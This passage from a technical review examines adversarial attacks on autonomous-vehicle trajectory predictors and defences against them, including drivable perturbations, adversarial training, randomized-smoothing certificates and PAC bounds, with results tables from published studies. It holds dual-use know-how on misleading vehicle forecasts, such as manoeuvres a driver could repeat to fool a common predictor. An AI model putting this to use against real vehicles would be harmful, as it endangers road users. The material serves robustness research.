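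In the constant-velocity formula, errors e0 and e_h in the two measured positions move the forecast by (1 + T/h)·e0 − (T/h)·e_h. Suppose that each position may be off by up to 0.2 m. The forecast moves furthest when the two errors point in opposite directions, and the shift is then

0.2 m · (1 + 2T/h)

For a forecast 3 s ahead, this gives a worst-case error of 1.4 m if the measurements are 1 s apart and 12.2 m if they are 0.1 s apart.

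The table compares these worst cases with random errors, each equally likely to take any value between −0.2 m and 0.2 m. It also includes the straight line fitted through fifty positions over five seconds.

| How the predictor estimates speed | Standard deviation with random errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Two positions, 1 s apart | 0.58 m | 1.4 m |
| Two positions, 0.1 s apart | 5.0 m | 12.2 m |
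| Line fitted through 5 s of positions | 0.06 m | 0.67 m |

The fitted line reduces the random error by a factor of nine compared with two positions one second apart, but it only halves the worst-case error. Random errors in fifty positions mostly cancel, while an opponent can choose errors that add up. Making a predictor tolerant of noise therefore protects it much less against manipulation than against noise.

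The 12.2 m shift also requires falsified measurements. To produce the same two positions by driving, a car would have to move from 0.2 m behind its normal position to 0.2 m ahead of it within 0.1 s. That takes an acceleration of about 80 m/s², eight times that of gravity. If the driver can speed up or slow down by at most 2 m/s², the largest shift is 3.7 m.

### Distance, normal driving and vehicle dynamics

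The simplest set of allowed manipulations limits only how far each past position can move. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a limit of 0.5 m, or 1 m in a harder test. This set is easy to define and search, but it includes zigzag paths that no car could drive.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, wanted attacks that a real driver could carry out. They limited the shift in the car's path to 1 m, which keeps a car of ordinary width inside its lane if it normally drives in the centre. They also kept the car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean, so that the altered path would resemble normal driving.

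Attacks on three models, tested on 100 scenes from each of three datasets, raised ADE by 167 per cent and FDE by 150 per cent on average. In 62 per cent of attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane width on average.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the limit on the shifts for one dataset, Apolloscape. ADE rose by 239 per cent with shifts of up to 1 m and by 86 per cent with shifts of up to 0.2 m. With the 0.2 m limit, the attacks pushed the forecasts an average of 1.31 m sideways or 1.40 m lengthways over three seconds. Under the same limit, the constant-velocity formula would be off by an average of up to 1.6 m over that period, using two positions half a second apart as in Apolloscape. The learned models thus seem to have magnified small input errors about as much as the simplest predictor does.

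A vehicle makes a new forecast several times a second, so one bad forecast may do little harm. When Zhang and colleagues required a single altered path to mislead every forecast for three seconds, ADE rose by 142 per cent, compared with 239 per cent without that requirement. The allowed set therefore also includes how long an attack must work, which testers often leave out when they quote a single percentage.

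In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) objected that limits taken from a dataset do not describe what a car can do. The largest acceleration in nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving, is over 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches about 10 m/s². The dataset gives positions only twice a second, which is too seldom to estimate acceleration reliably.

One attack uses vehicle dynamics to define the set of allowed paths. A simple model of a car computes each new position, heading and speed from the acceleration and the curvature of the path. The attack changes the acceleration and curvature within realistic limits, so a car could follow the altered path. That path must also stay within 1 m of the original and keep away from other vehicles.

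The table shows the results for AgentFormer, a model that also uses the map, on nuScenes.

| Attack | ADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 m | 28.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 2.34 m | 34.3% |
| The same attack with real vehicle limits | 1.88 m | 29.2% |
| AdvDO, final state of the history unchanged | 2.23 m | 34.5% |
| AdvDO, first state of the history unchanged | 3.39 m | 44.0% |

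About a tenth of the paths from the original attack by Zhang and colleagues broke the curvature limit. When limited to what real vehicles can do, the attack had almost no effect on AgentFormer. AdvDO nearly doubled the error without breaking the curvature limit, so the weak result of the first attack doesn't show that AgentFormer is safe from every manoeuvre a driver could perform.

The 1.88 m was therefore far below the worst case. A tester can report only the largest error that a search has found. The true maximum may be larger, so a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrajRS* that defences without a proof often fail against more sophisticated attacks, so some researchers try to prove a bound instead.

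### When the right answer changes

When an attacker falsifies the measurements of a vehicle's path, the recorded future is still the correct answer, as it is with sensor noise. If a driver actually follows the altered path, the recorded future may no longer be correct. Most of the early studies describe an attacker who drives the altered path, but they still score the forecast against the recorded future.

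In the recurring example, the driver who shifts the forecast by 3.7 m falls 0.2 m behind the original position and then accelerates at 2 m/s² until the car is 0.2 m ahead. At the latest measurement, the car is travelling about 1.3 m/s faster than before. If it keeps that speed, it will be at 34.0 m after three seconds. The formula predicts 33.7 m, an error of 0.3 m. A tester who compares the forecast with the original 30 m would report an error of 3.7 m, wrongly counting the predictor's response to the car's higher speed as error.

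*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus et al., 2025) describes a similar case at a junction. An attacker wants to turn left but alters their approach so that the self-driving car will predict otherwise. The altered approach may make the left turn impossible. A prediction that the attacker will not turn left is then correct, but the usual test counts it as a successful attack.

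One reply, from Cao, Xiao and colleagues, is to keep the deviations small so that the history keeps its meaning. Small deviations don't guarantee this, because a small change in position can come with a considerable change in speed or heading. In the example, the car stays within 0.2 m of its original position throughout the history, yet its future changes by 4 m.

Requiring realistic vehicle dynamics ensures that a car could have driven the altered history, but not that it could then follow the recorded future.

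The test in the fourth row of the AdvDO table comes closer to solving this problem, although Cao, Xiao and colleagues included it for other reasons. The altered history ends in the car's original state, so the recorded future should still be reachable. ADE rose by 22 per cent, compared with 85 per cent when only the first state was unchanged. Some of the difference may arise because the recorded future was no longer correct when the final state could change. But fixing the final state also gives the attacker fewer ways to alter the history, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

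Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues instead alter the future as well as the past. The car must be able to drive the whole path, and its future must stay close to the recorded one. The same idea can be applied to the constant-velocity formula, with these largest shifts at three seconds:

| Allowed set | Positions 1 s apart | Positions 0.1 s apart |
|---|---|---|
| Each past position within 0.2 m of the original | 1.4 m | 12.2 m |
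| Also drivable, with speed changes of at most 2 m/s² | 1.4 m | 3.7 m |
| Also within 0.2 m of the original in the future | 1.4 m | 2.6 m |

In the last row, the car actually ends up within 0.2 m of the 30 m mark, so at least 2.4 m of the 2.6 m shift is error. When positions are one second apart, the restrictions make no difference, because a driver can produce the worst case by accelerating gently and then continuing as before.

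Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues used left turns from a driving simulator to test this approach on Trajectron++, a model that outputs many possible paths. The model received 1.2 seconds of history and predicted the next 1.2 seconds. The attacks could move a past position by up to 0.9 m.

| What the attack alters | ADE | Mean acceleration in the altered history |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
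| Positions | 4.045 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, with Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 m | 49 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, with the future also constrained | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Most of the apparent vulnerability disappeared once the manipulated path had to be one that a car could drive and still complete its turn afterward. The limits from Zhang and colleagues barely helped, partly because the simulator data includes collisions with extreme accelerations, which made those limits very loose. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues conclude that undrivable inputs are not a valid test of a predictor and that a simple filter could detect them.

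This conclusion seems right for an attacker who manipulates the prediction by driving. An attacker who alters the data is not bound by vehicle dynamics, so the 4.045 m error could still matter for a vehicle that has no such filter. The study also tested only one model on one manoeuvre. Constraining the future trajectory reduced the largest shift in the history from 0.84 to 0.15 m, so the smaller error partly reflects a smaller change to the input.

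Even the constrained attack more than doubled the error. The measured effect of an attack also depends on the metric. In another test, the attack searched for a path that led to a collision while the forecast still looked safe. ADE stayed near its clean value, between 0.105 and 0.123 m, but 72 per cent of the altered paths ended in a collision. A small worst-case distance error would not have ruled out these collisions.

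It is harder to judge whether a future is likely than whether it is reachable. If a car drifts towards the lane marking and then continues straight on, its path is drivable. But many drivers who drift like that are about to change lanes, so a good predictor should give some weight to a lane change. Zhang and colleagues scored only the most probable path from Trajectron++, so a model that ranked a lane change first and straight driving second got no credit for the second. Cao, Xu and colleagues used the best of five paths, which is more lenient. Neither method shows what drivers usually do after the altered history, because no driver in the recordings followed it.

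### Attacks under tighter limits

The stricter tests have not made the problem go away. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied the approach from the 2025 study to two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT. They used the left turns from the simulator, called L-GAP, and recordings of German roundabouts, called rounD. With no defence and a perturbation limit of 0.25 m, ADE changed as follows:

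| Model and dataset | Original data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 m | 0.663 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 m | 1.867 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 m | 4.989 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 m | 0.655 m |

On the roundabouts, Trajectron++ was more accurate than ADAPT before the attack but far less accurate under it. Its error rose more than fortyfold, while ADAPT's rose by 22 per cent. On the left turns, Trajectron++ remained more accurate, and its error grew by a smaller percentage than ADAPT's. Neither model was therefore more robust in both scenarios. The training data probably matters too, and *STEP* (2025) links larger, more diverse datasets to smaller losses under attack.

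Zhang and colleagues had already found in 2022 that a model with lower error on original data can have higher error under attack. On NGSIM, a dataset of motorway traffic, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 2.31 m on original data to 9.64 m under attack, while that of a simpler model, FQA, rose from 5.44 to 7.05 m. They explain that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes elsewhere in the history have little effect on it. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that three types of model differed in their sensitivity to attack even though all had very low clean errors at road junctions.

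In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) increased prediction errors by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2 using only the model's outputs, which shows that an attacker does not need to know how the model works inside. In other tests, they made the model misidentify the intended manoeuvre in 41 to 81 per cent of attacks, with changes of less than 0.45 m.

Li and colleagues set no explicit physical limits and argue that a path close to the original will be realistic anyway. Whether this is true depends on the time between measurements. If consecutive positions at intervals Δt shift by δ in alternating directions, the implied acceleration changes by up to 4δ/Δt². For δ = 0.45 m, this is 180 m/s² at ten measurements a second, but 7.2 m/s² at two a second, the usual rate in the two datasets they used. The second figure is close to what a car can reach in hard braking, so their claim is more plausible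 than it would be for densely sampled tracks. However, even if the altered path is realistic, the recorded future may no longer be the correct prediction for it.

### Training against the worst case

Developers can include attacks in the training itself, which is called adversarial training. They look for model parameters θ that make the worst-case error as small as possible:

min over θ of E[max over d in S of L(f_θ(X + d), Y)]

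Here L is the training loss and E is the mean over the training scenes. At each step, a search finds a perturbation that worsens the current model's predictions, and training then adjusts the model to predict well despite it.

Defending a model against deliberate manipulation often makes its forecasts worse on ordinary data. Hagenus and colleagues noted this in several of the papers they surveyed. Cao, Xu and colleagues developed a method called RobustTraj to reduce this loss of accuracy, and compared it with other defences using the AgentFormer model and the nuScenes dataset. In their tests, the attacks could move each position by up to 0.5 m.

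| Training | ADE on clean data | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m |
| Random perturbations and smoothed tracks | 2.17 m | 4.14 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m |

RobustTraj reduced the error under attack by 46 per cent and increased the clean error by about 3 per cent. Standard adversarial training increased the clean error by 35 per cent and protected the model less well. The third row combines two defences that Zhang and colleagues proposed.

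RobustTraj differs from standard adversarial training in three main ways. First, it removes AgentFormer's randomness during the search for harmful perturbations. AgentFormer draws random numbers to produce different possible paths, which can keep the search from finding the most harmful perturbations. Second, RobustTraj trains on clean scenes alongside attacked ones and penalises large changes in the model's internal summary of the history. Third, it adds artificial but drivable paths to the data.

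In tests on a smaller version of AgentFormer, the improved search alone cut the error under attack to 3.88 m, compared with 5.44 m for standard adversarial training. The other changes lowered it only slightly more, to 3.69 m, but they reduced the clean error from 2.61 to 2.14 m, close to the 2.05 m of ordinary training.

The 46 per cent figure measures robustness only relative to an unprotected model, and RobustTraj's own error still grows by 43 per cent under attack. The attack is also limited only in how far it can move a track, so many of the attacked tracks may be impossible to drive. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how well the method protects against attacks by a real driver.

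Cao, Xiao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on drivable attacks, using the standard method. Under their strongest attack, its ADE fell from 3.39 to 2.54 m and its miss rate from 44.0 to 36.4 per cent, but its miss rate on clean data rose from 28.2 to 35.1 per cent. Training on the less realistic attacks from Zhang and colleagues gave a higher ADE under the same attack (2.81 m) and a higher miss rate on clean data (37.8 per cent). The choice of the set of allowed attacks therefore affects the quality of the trained model as well as the test result.

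### Are worst cases too rare to matter?

The worst perturbations hardly ever occur by chance. If the errors in two positions one second apart are random, independent and no larger than 0.2 m, the error of the constant-velocity forecast comes within 10% of its worst case about 1% of the time. For a line fitted through fifty positions, this practically never happens. A developer might reasonably question whether guarding against such inputs justifies losing accuracy in everyday traffic.

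Zhang and colleagues argue that their attacks find "worst but realistic cases". Attacked tracks often change speed abruptly, but so do some ordinary ones. Their best detector caught 88 per cent of the attacked tracks and wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the normal ones. This overlap shows that attacked tracks are not obviously abnormal, but it does not show that a driver will ever produce one by accident.

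There is better evidence that the attacks expose weaknesses common to many models. About 90 per cent of the altered paths that Zhang and colleagues designed for one model also increased the error of another. Cao, Xu and colleagues go further and treat attacks as a proxy for the worst that a model may do in unseen situations. If that were right, adversarial training should also help with unfamiliar traffic. Their main results cannot confirm this, because they compare clean and attacked scenes from a single dataset. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean scenes, which counts somewhat against the idea, although ordinary test scenes may contain too few difficult situations for a benefit to show.

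The numbers above also allow a rough estimate of how common the bad cases would have to be. Suppose that a share q of all scenes is as harmful as the attacks and the rest are clean. Adversarial training then lowers the average error only if

q > clean loss / (clean loss + gain under attack)

For RobustTraj, the loss is 0.05 m and the gain is 2.36 m, so q, the share of scenes that are attacks, must exceed about 2 per cent for the gain to outweigh the loss. The threshold is 34 per cent for standard adversarial training in the same experiment and 48 per cent for the miss rates in AdvDO.

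Even 2 per cent is far more than chance would produce. If only average error matters, the objection therefore holds against all three methods, though only narrowly against RobustTraj. But one error of 5 m adds no more to an average than five errors of 1 m, even though the large error is much more likely to put a car in the wrong lane. Bad cases also need not arise by chance, because anyone who finds a manoeuvre that reliably misleads a common predictor can repeat it in front of every vehicle that uses that predictor.

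## Certified limits on prediction error

An attack gives only a lower limit on a predictor's worst-case error, so a failed attack does not prove that the predictor is robust. A certificate gives an upper limit. It proves that no perturbation up to a stated size, the certified radius R, can break a stated property. If the property is that the error stays within a tolerance s, the certificate is

D(f(X + d), Y) ≤ s for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ R

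Here ‖d‖ is usually the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the changes in the input.

The constant-velocity formula has an exact certificate. With measurements 1 s apart and a forecast 3 s ahead, errors e0 and e_h in the two positions move the forecast by 4e0 − 3e_h. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|4e0 − 3e_h| ≤ √(4² + 3²) · √(e0² + e_h²) = 5‖d‖

A tolerance of 2 m therefore allows a perturbation of up to 2/5 = 0.4 m. This is the largest possible radius, because errors of 0.32 m and −0.24 m have a norm of 0.4 m and move the forecast by exactly 2 m.

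This radius guarantees that the forecast stays close to the clean forecast, which *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls pure robustness. Label robustness requires the forecast to stay close to the ground truth, so the clean forecast's error uses up part of the tolerance. If the clean forecast is 1 m off, the radius falls to (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2 m. The braking car has no radius because its clean forecast is 9 m off, which exceeds the 2 m tolerance.

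### Every predicted path or only the best one

Most learned models predict several paths, so a certificate must specify which ones have to stay near the ground truth. In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues give two definitions. In both, the past track of the target and of each neighbour may change by up to r in Euclidean norm, and the error measure D is either average displacement error (ADE) or final displacement error (FDE).

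- **Robustness for all possible predictions:** every path that the model may output stays within s of the ground truth.
- **Robustness for the optimal prediction:** the path closest to the ground truth stays within s of it.

Suppose a car approaches a junction and drives straight on, ending 30 m ahead after three seconds. A model predicts two paths, a straight one that ends 30 m ahead and a right turn that ends 15 m ahead and 10 m to the side. The permitted perturbations move either endpoint by at most 1 m, and the threshold is an FDE of 2 m. The straight path always ends within 1 m of the recorded endpoint, so the model is robust for the optimal prediction. The turn always ends at least 17 m from the recorded endpoint, so the model is not robust for all predictions and would fail that test even without a perturbation.

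The model could pass only if it stopped predicting a plausible turn or the tester raised the threshold to about 19 m. Zhang and colleagues give this problem as one reason for their best-path definition.

However, like minADE_K and minFDE_K, the best-path definition does not use the probabilities of the predicted paths. The model would still pass if a perturbation cut the probability of the straight path from 90 to 5 per cent.

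### Randomized smoothing step by step

The constant-velocity certificate was easy to calculate because the formula is linear. Exact methods also exist for neural networks, but they often require impractical amounts of computation. TrajRS instead uses randomized smoothing, which requires only the model's outputs. The procedure for one recorded scene is as follows.

1. Make n copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every agent's past positions.
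2. Run the model on each copy and check whether the chosen property holds, for example whether the best path is within s of the ground truth.
3. Call the probability that it holds p. The smoothed model counts the scene as safe if p is at least one half.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound p_L for p from the number of successes.
5. If p_L is above one half, the certified radius is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_L), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

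If p_L is 0.9 and σ is 0.3 m, for example, R is 0.38 m.

The formula in the last step comes from asking how far p can fall when somebody shifts the input by d. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but if d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. The least favourable case is one in which all the unsafe inputs lie beyond a flat boundary and the shift points straight at it. The probability then falls to

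Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ)

and no other arrangement of unsafe inputs can make it fall further. It reaches one half when ‖d‖ = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Because the method assumes this least favourable case, its radius can be smaller than the true one. For a car at a steady speed, with the constant-velocity formula and noise of σ = 0.3 m along the road, the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 m, so about 82 per cent fall within 2 m of the truth. Even if the tester knew this percentage exactly, the certified radius would be 0.27 m, while the true radius for the smoothed formula is about 0.4 m.

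### A perfect record still has a ceiling

The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose that all 1,000 noisy copies are safe and the significance level is 0.001. A model with p = 0.9931 would produce 1,000 successes in a row about once in a thousand attempts, so the record cannot rule out that value:

p_L = 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931

R = 0.3 m · Φ⁻¹(0.9931) ≈ 0.74 m

With σ = 0.3 m, no model can get a larger radius from 1,000 samples, however robust it is. Using 10,000 samples would raise the maximum radius only to 0.96 m.

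Zhang and colleagues used these settings to test robustness for all predictions on a person walking outside a hotel, from the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings. The table gives the certified radius for each ADE threshold.

| Smoothed model | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| MID | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m | 0.73 m |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 m | 0.48 m | 0.70 m |
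| MemoNet | none | 0.17 m | 0.38 m | 0.56 m |

The repeated 0.73 m is the highest value the test can give. It matches the calculation above if the significance level is halved, as in a two-sided confidence interval. Trajectron++ and MID may therefore differ in robustness even though both have this value.

The larger thresholds are lenient. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6.7 m during the 4.8-second forecast. A forecast that this pedestrian would stand still has an ADE of 3.6 m, so it would count as safe at a threshold of 4 or 5 m.

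In practice, the requirement on "all predictions" is also weaker than in the definition. The test draws 1,000 paths for each noisy copy and accepts the copy if the sample supports the conclusion that at least 99 per cent of the model's paths are safe. With these settings, a copy passes with at most one unsafe path among the 1,000. The test needs a million forecasts for one pedestrian.

For the best-path definition, Zhang and colleagues tested 500 randomly chosen cases from ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. The threshold on ETH/UCY was an ADE of 2 m. Smoothing affected accuracy very differently across models. With σ = 1 m, MemoNet's best-of-20 ADE rose from 0.21 to 0.59 m, while Trajectron++'s fell from 0.29 to 0.26 m. AgentFormer's halved to 0.14 m at σ = 0.1 m but rose to 0.41 m at σ = 1 m. Zhang and colleagues think the gains come from how they choose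 the final paths. They cluster all the noisy forecasts and take the most central path of each cluster.

They also attacked the original models on ETH/UCY. Up to the ceiling, the share of cases certified for the smoothed models was higher than the share in which the original models withstood the attack. This is good evidence that smoothing helped, because a stronger attack could only widen the gap.

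### What the TrajRS radius covers

The definition in *TrajRS* lets every agent's track move by r at the same time. The theorem, however, limits the norm of a single vector that contains all the tracks. If the target and its N neighbours each move by r, that vector has a norm of r√(N + 1), so the theorem supports the definition only up to

r = R/√(N + 1)

The published radii are values of R. With eight neighbours, a radius of 0.73 m allows 0.24 m per agent. If each agent's share is spread evenly over its eight observed positions, each position can move by about 9 cm. An attacker who changes only one position of one agent can use the full 0.73 m.

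The certificate also applies to the smoothed model's majority outcome. At any input within the radius, at least half of the noisy copies would have the property. This does not guarantee that the original model would give a safe forecast if run once on the perturbed input without added noise. The theorem also does not bound the path that the clustering step would choose for that input.

Checking whether a forecast is safe requires the ground truth, which a vehicle on the road does not have until the forecast period has passed. TrajRS can therefore audit recorded cases, but it cannot determine how much a planner should rely on the current forecast.

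A certificate avoids the objection that attack-based tests may use tracks that nobody could walk or drive. The ball of permitted perturbations includes such tracks, but a limit that holds for the whole ball also holds for the realistic tracks in it. Certificates are still open to the objection that the recorded future may not fit the altered track.

### A statistical guarantee for the original model

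TrajPAC leaves the model unchanged and approximates its error near one recorded input with a simpler function, called a surrogate. The tester draws random inputs from a box around the recorded one, in which each coordinate may move by up to r, runs the model on them, and fits a linear function to the resulting errors. The margin λ is the largest gap between this function and any sampled error. The function's maximum over the box is easy to calculate, and adding λ to it gives an upper limit on the error.

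If this limit is below the threshold, the answer is "yes". If it is above and the tester finds an input that pushes the error above the threshold, the answer is "no". Otherwise the answer is "unknown".

The guarantee is of the kind called probably approximately correct (PAC). With confidence 1 − η, the surrogate is wrong by more than λ for at most a share ε of the random inputs. For N neighbours and T_p past positions per agent, the number of samples must be at least

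(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T_p(N + 1) + 1)

In *TrajPAC*, Zhang and colleagues set ε and η to 0.01 and used eight past positions. With these settings, the method needs about 4,300 samples for a lone pedestrian and about 30,000 for one with eight neighbours. To reduce the number of samples, they first identified the most influential coordinates, then refitted only those.

Their definitions cover every path a model may output, but their experiments scored the best of 20 paths. They tested four models on 15 pedestrians from ETH/UCY, with r = 0.03 m and a label-robustness threshold of 1 m. The table gives the upper limit on ADE for one of these pedestrians as r grows.

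| r | MemoNet | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 m | 0.98 m | 1.01 m |
| 0.05 m | 1.12 m | 1.07 m |
| 0.1 m | 1.49 m | 1.12 m |

With a perturbation of 0.03 m, MemoNet passed and Trajectron++ was "unknown", although their limits differed by only 3 cm. At 0.1 m, the largest error in the samples was 1.14 m for MemoNet, which exceeds the threshold, and 0.91 m for Trajectron++, which does not. Which model is more robust therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

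A damaging perturbation may still exist when TrajPAC passes a case, because errors may exceed the limit in up to 1 per cent of the box, and an attacker would look for that part. This hardly matters for the constant-velocity formula, because the most harmful 1 per cent of random shifts exceed the rest by no more than about a tenth. A neural network could behave much worse in a small region. Zhang and colleagues attacked Trajectron++ and AgentFormer and found no counterexample in any case that TrajPAC had passed. This is reassuring, but again, a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists.

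Pure robustness needs no ground truth, so a vehicle could in principle check it while driving, but sampling is too slow for this to be practical. Trajectron++ produced about 52 samples a second, so the 42,000 samples TrajPAC used for each case take over 13 minutes.

### Bounds around the smoothed forecast

A region guaranteed to contain the forecast would be more useful to a planner. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) calculate one in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*. They add noise to the observed track many times, run the predictor on each copy, and take the median of each predicted coordinate as the smoothed forecast. For any perturbation of norm at most R, each coordinate of that forecast stays between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the noisy predictions.

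With R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. For the constant-velocity formula, the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 5σ, and the percentiles lie R/σ standard deviations from the median, so the bounds are 5R on either side of the median for any σ. For R = 0.4 m this gives 2 m, the same as the exact certificate.

Averaging the noisy forecasts also works, but only if the model's outputs have known limits, and predicted positions have none. Bahari and colleagues therefore limited each coordinate to the range the model had predicted on its training data. The resulting bounds were much wider than those from the median, probably because a few extreme forecasts can shift an average substantially.

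They tested four predictors on Trajnet++, a benchmark of pedestrian recordings, using nine past positions to predict the next twelve. They set R to 0.1 m, used 100 noisy copies and varied σ from 0.08 to 0.4 m. At the smallest σ, smoothing raised FDE by 1 to 6 per cent. Larger values of σ gave tighter bounds but less accurate forecasts. The certified FDE in the next table is the distance from the ground truth to the farthest point within the bounds.

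| Predictor | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Certified FDE | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 46% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 57% |

EqMotion had the lowest ordinary error, but D-Pool had the lowest certified error. The last column shows how often a neighbour was inside the bounds. The smoothed forecasts themselves collided with a neighbour in only 8 to 11 per cent of cases. In a crowd, bounds that reach about a metre from the forecast often include another person, so a planner that avoided the whole region would stop very often.

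Adding a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from tracks before they reach the predictor, reduced the bounds from 1.20 to 0.78 m at an FDE of 1.2 m. EqMotion's bounds grew from 0.99 to 1.21 m when the perturbation could alter every agent's track instead of only the target's.

For models that predict several paths, Bahari and colleagues certify each path separately and report the one with the lowest certified FDE. With 20 paths, EqMotion's certified FDE fell to 1.38 m. *TrajRS*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes this framework as certifying only the best path, which is true of the reported score, but the calculation certifies every path.

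The supplement to the published version, *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), reports an attack on EqMotion in which perturbations with a norm of up to 0.1 m raised the original model's FDE from 1.12 to 1.73 m on part of the data. The true worst case may be higher. The smoothed model's guaranteed worst case was 1.87 m, only 0.14 m above the error that this single attack caused in the original model.

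Bahari and colleagues criticise TrajPAC for offering only a probabilistic guarantee, but their own bounds also depend on sampling. Their published algorithm, a high-level outline, applies the percentile formula to the 100 noisy forecasts without allowing for sampling error. To be 99.9 per cent sure of covering the true 69th percentile, a tester would have to use the 84th of 100 sorted values. This would nearly double the bounds for the constant-velocity formula.

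The radius is also small. A norm of 0.1 m, spread evenly over nine positions, is about 3 cm per position. Salehi and colleagues simulated sensing noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm per coordinate for an agent 50 m away. This gives a nine-position track a typical noise norm of 0.21 m, so most such tracks would fall outside the guarantee. TrajPAC's radius of 0.03 m applies to each coordinate separately, so it allows a norm of up to 0.12 m over eight positions.

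### From pedestrians to vehicles

TrajPAC, TrajRS, and Bahari and colleagues all tested their certificates on pedestrian datasets. Cars move several times faster than pedestrians, so the same relative error in speed produces a much larger error in position. Vehicle predictors also often use a map, and a certificate for perturbed positions does not cover a missing or outdated map.

Schumann and colleagues tried smoothing on vehicles but did not calculate a certificate. They averaged the forecasts for 20 noisy copies of each track. On the roundabouts, with attacks of up to 0.25 m, adding 0.25 m of noise to the positions cut the ADE of Trajectron++ under attack from 4.99 to 1.41 m, but raised its error without an attack from 0.12 to 0.34 m. When they added the noise to the car's control inputs, such as acceleration, and also used it in training, the error under attack fell to 0.49 m.

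The effect of smoothing depended heavily on the choice of noise. Without retraining, Trajectron++ smoothed with control noise at the 1 m level had an ADE of 10.6 m under attack, which was worse than with no smoothing. For ADAPT on the same roundabouts, control noise at the 0.25 m level reduced both the clean error and the error under attack.

Averaging predicted paths causes a particular problem at junctions. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an oncoming car that may turn left in front of the self-driving vehicle or wait for it to pass. In the average of these two paths, the car stops halfway through the turn.

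Their method first groups the noisy forecasts into clusters, ideally one for each manoeuvre. It then discards the most extreme values in each cluster and averages the rest. It outputs one of these averages, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its cluster. On left turns from a driving simulator, this brought the predicted distribution on average 27 per cent closer to the true one than smoothing without clusters did, measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other.

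The certificate gives a region for each cluster and a minimum probability, valid for every perturbation up to the chosen radius, that the smoothed forecast lies in one of these regions. A planner could check whether its path is clear if the other car turns, and separately whether it is clear if the other car waits, instead of avoiding one large region that covers both cases.

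## Ignoring irrelevant road users and responding to relevant ones

Most road users near a car have no influence on where it goes next. If a driver is following a van along a main road, a parked car fifty metres behind makes no difference. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) calls an agent non-causal if removing it would leave the target's true path unchanged. Under the paper's definition of robustness, a predictor's forecast should stay the same when a non-causal agent is removed from the input.

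Let g(X) be the path that the target really takes in scene X, f(X) the forecast, and X∖A the same scene without a set A of agents. The predictor is robust if

f(X∖A) = f(X) whenever g(X∖A) = g(X)

Here the contents of the scene change and the measurements stay exact, whereas noise changes only the measurements. The constant-velocity formula magnifies errors in measured positions, but it is completely robust to the deletion of other agents because it uses only the target's own track. As in other consistency tests, a model can pass even if its forecasts with and without the deleted agents are both inaccurate.

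### Asking people which agents matter

Roelofs and colleagues relied on human judgement to identify relevant road users, because nobody can replay a real traffic scene with one car removed. Annotators watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and marked every agent whose presence would influence a human driver in the self-driving vehicle's place. The labels therefore apply only to that vehicle, and the tests score forecasts of its own path, although on the road it mainly needs forecasts of other road users' paths.

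Five annotators judged each scene, and an agent was labelled causal if at least one of them chose it. They were told to include doubtful cases, because deleting an agent that did matter would spoil the test. On average, 13 per cent of the agents in a scene were labelled causal. Of these causal agents, 24 per cent were chosen by only one annotator. The non-causal group therefore contains few agents that mattered, but the causal group includes many that may have had no effect.

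Roelofs and colleagues then deleted agents from the input in four ways:

- all non-causal agents
- a random selection of non-causal agents, equal in number to the causal ones
- all stationary agents, such as parked cars
- all causal agents

### Gains and losses that cancel

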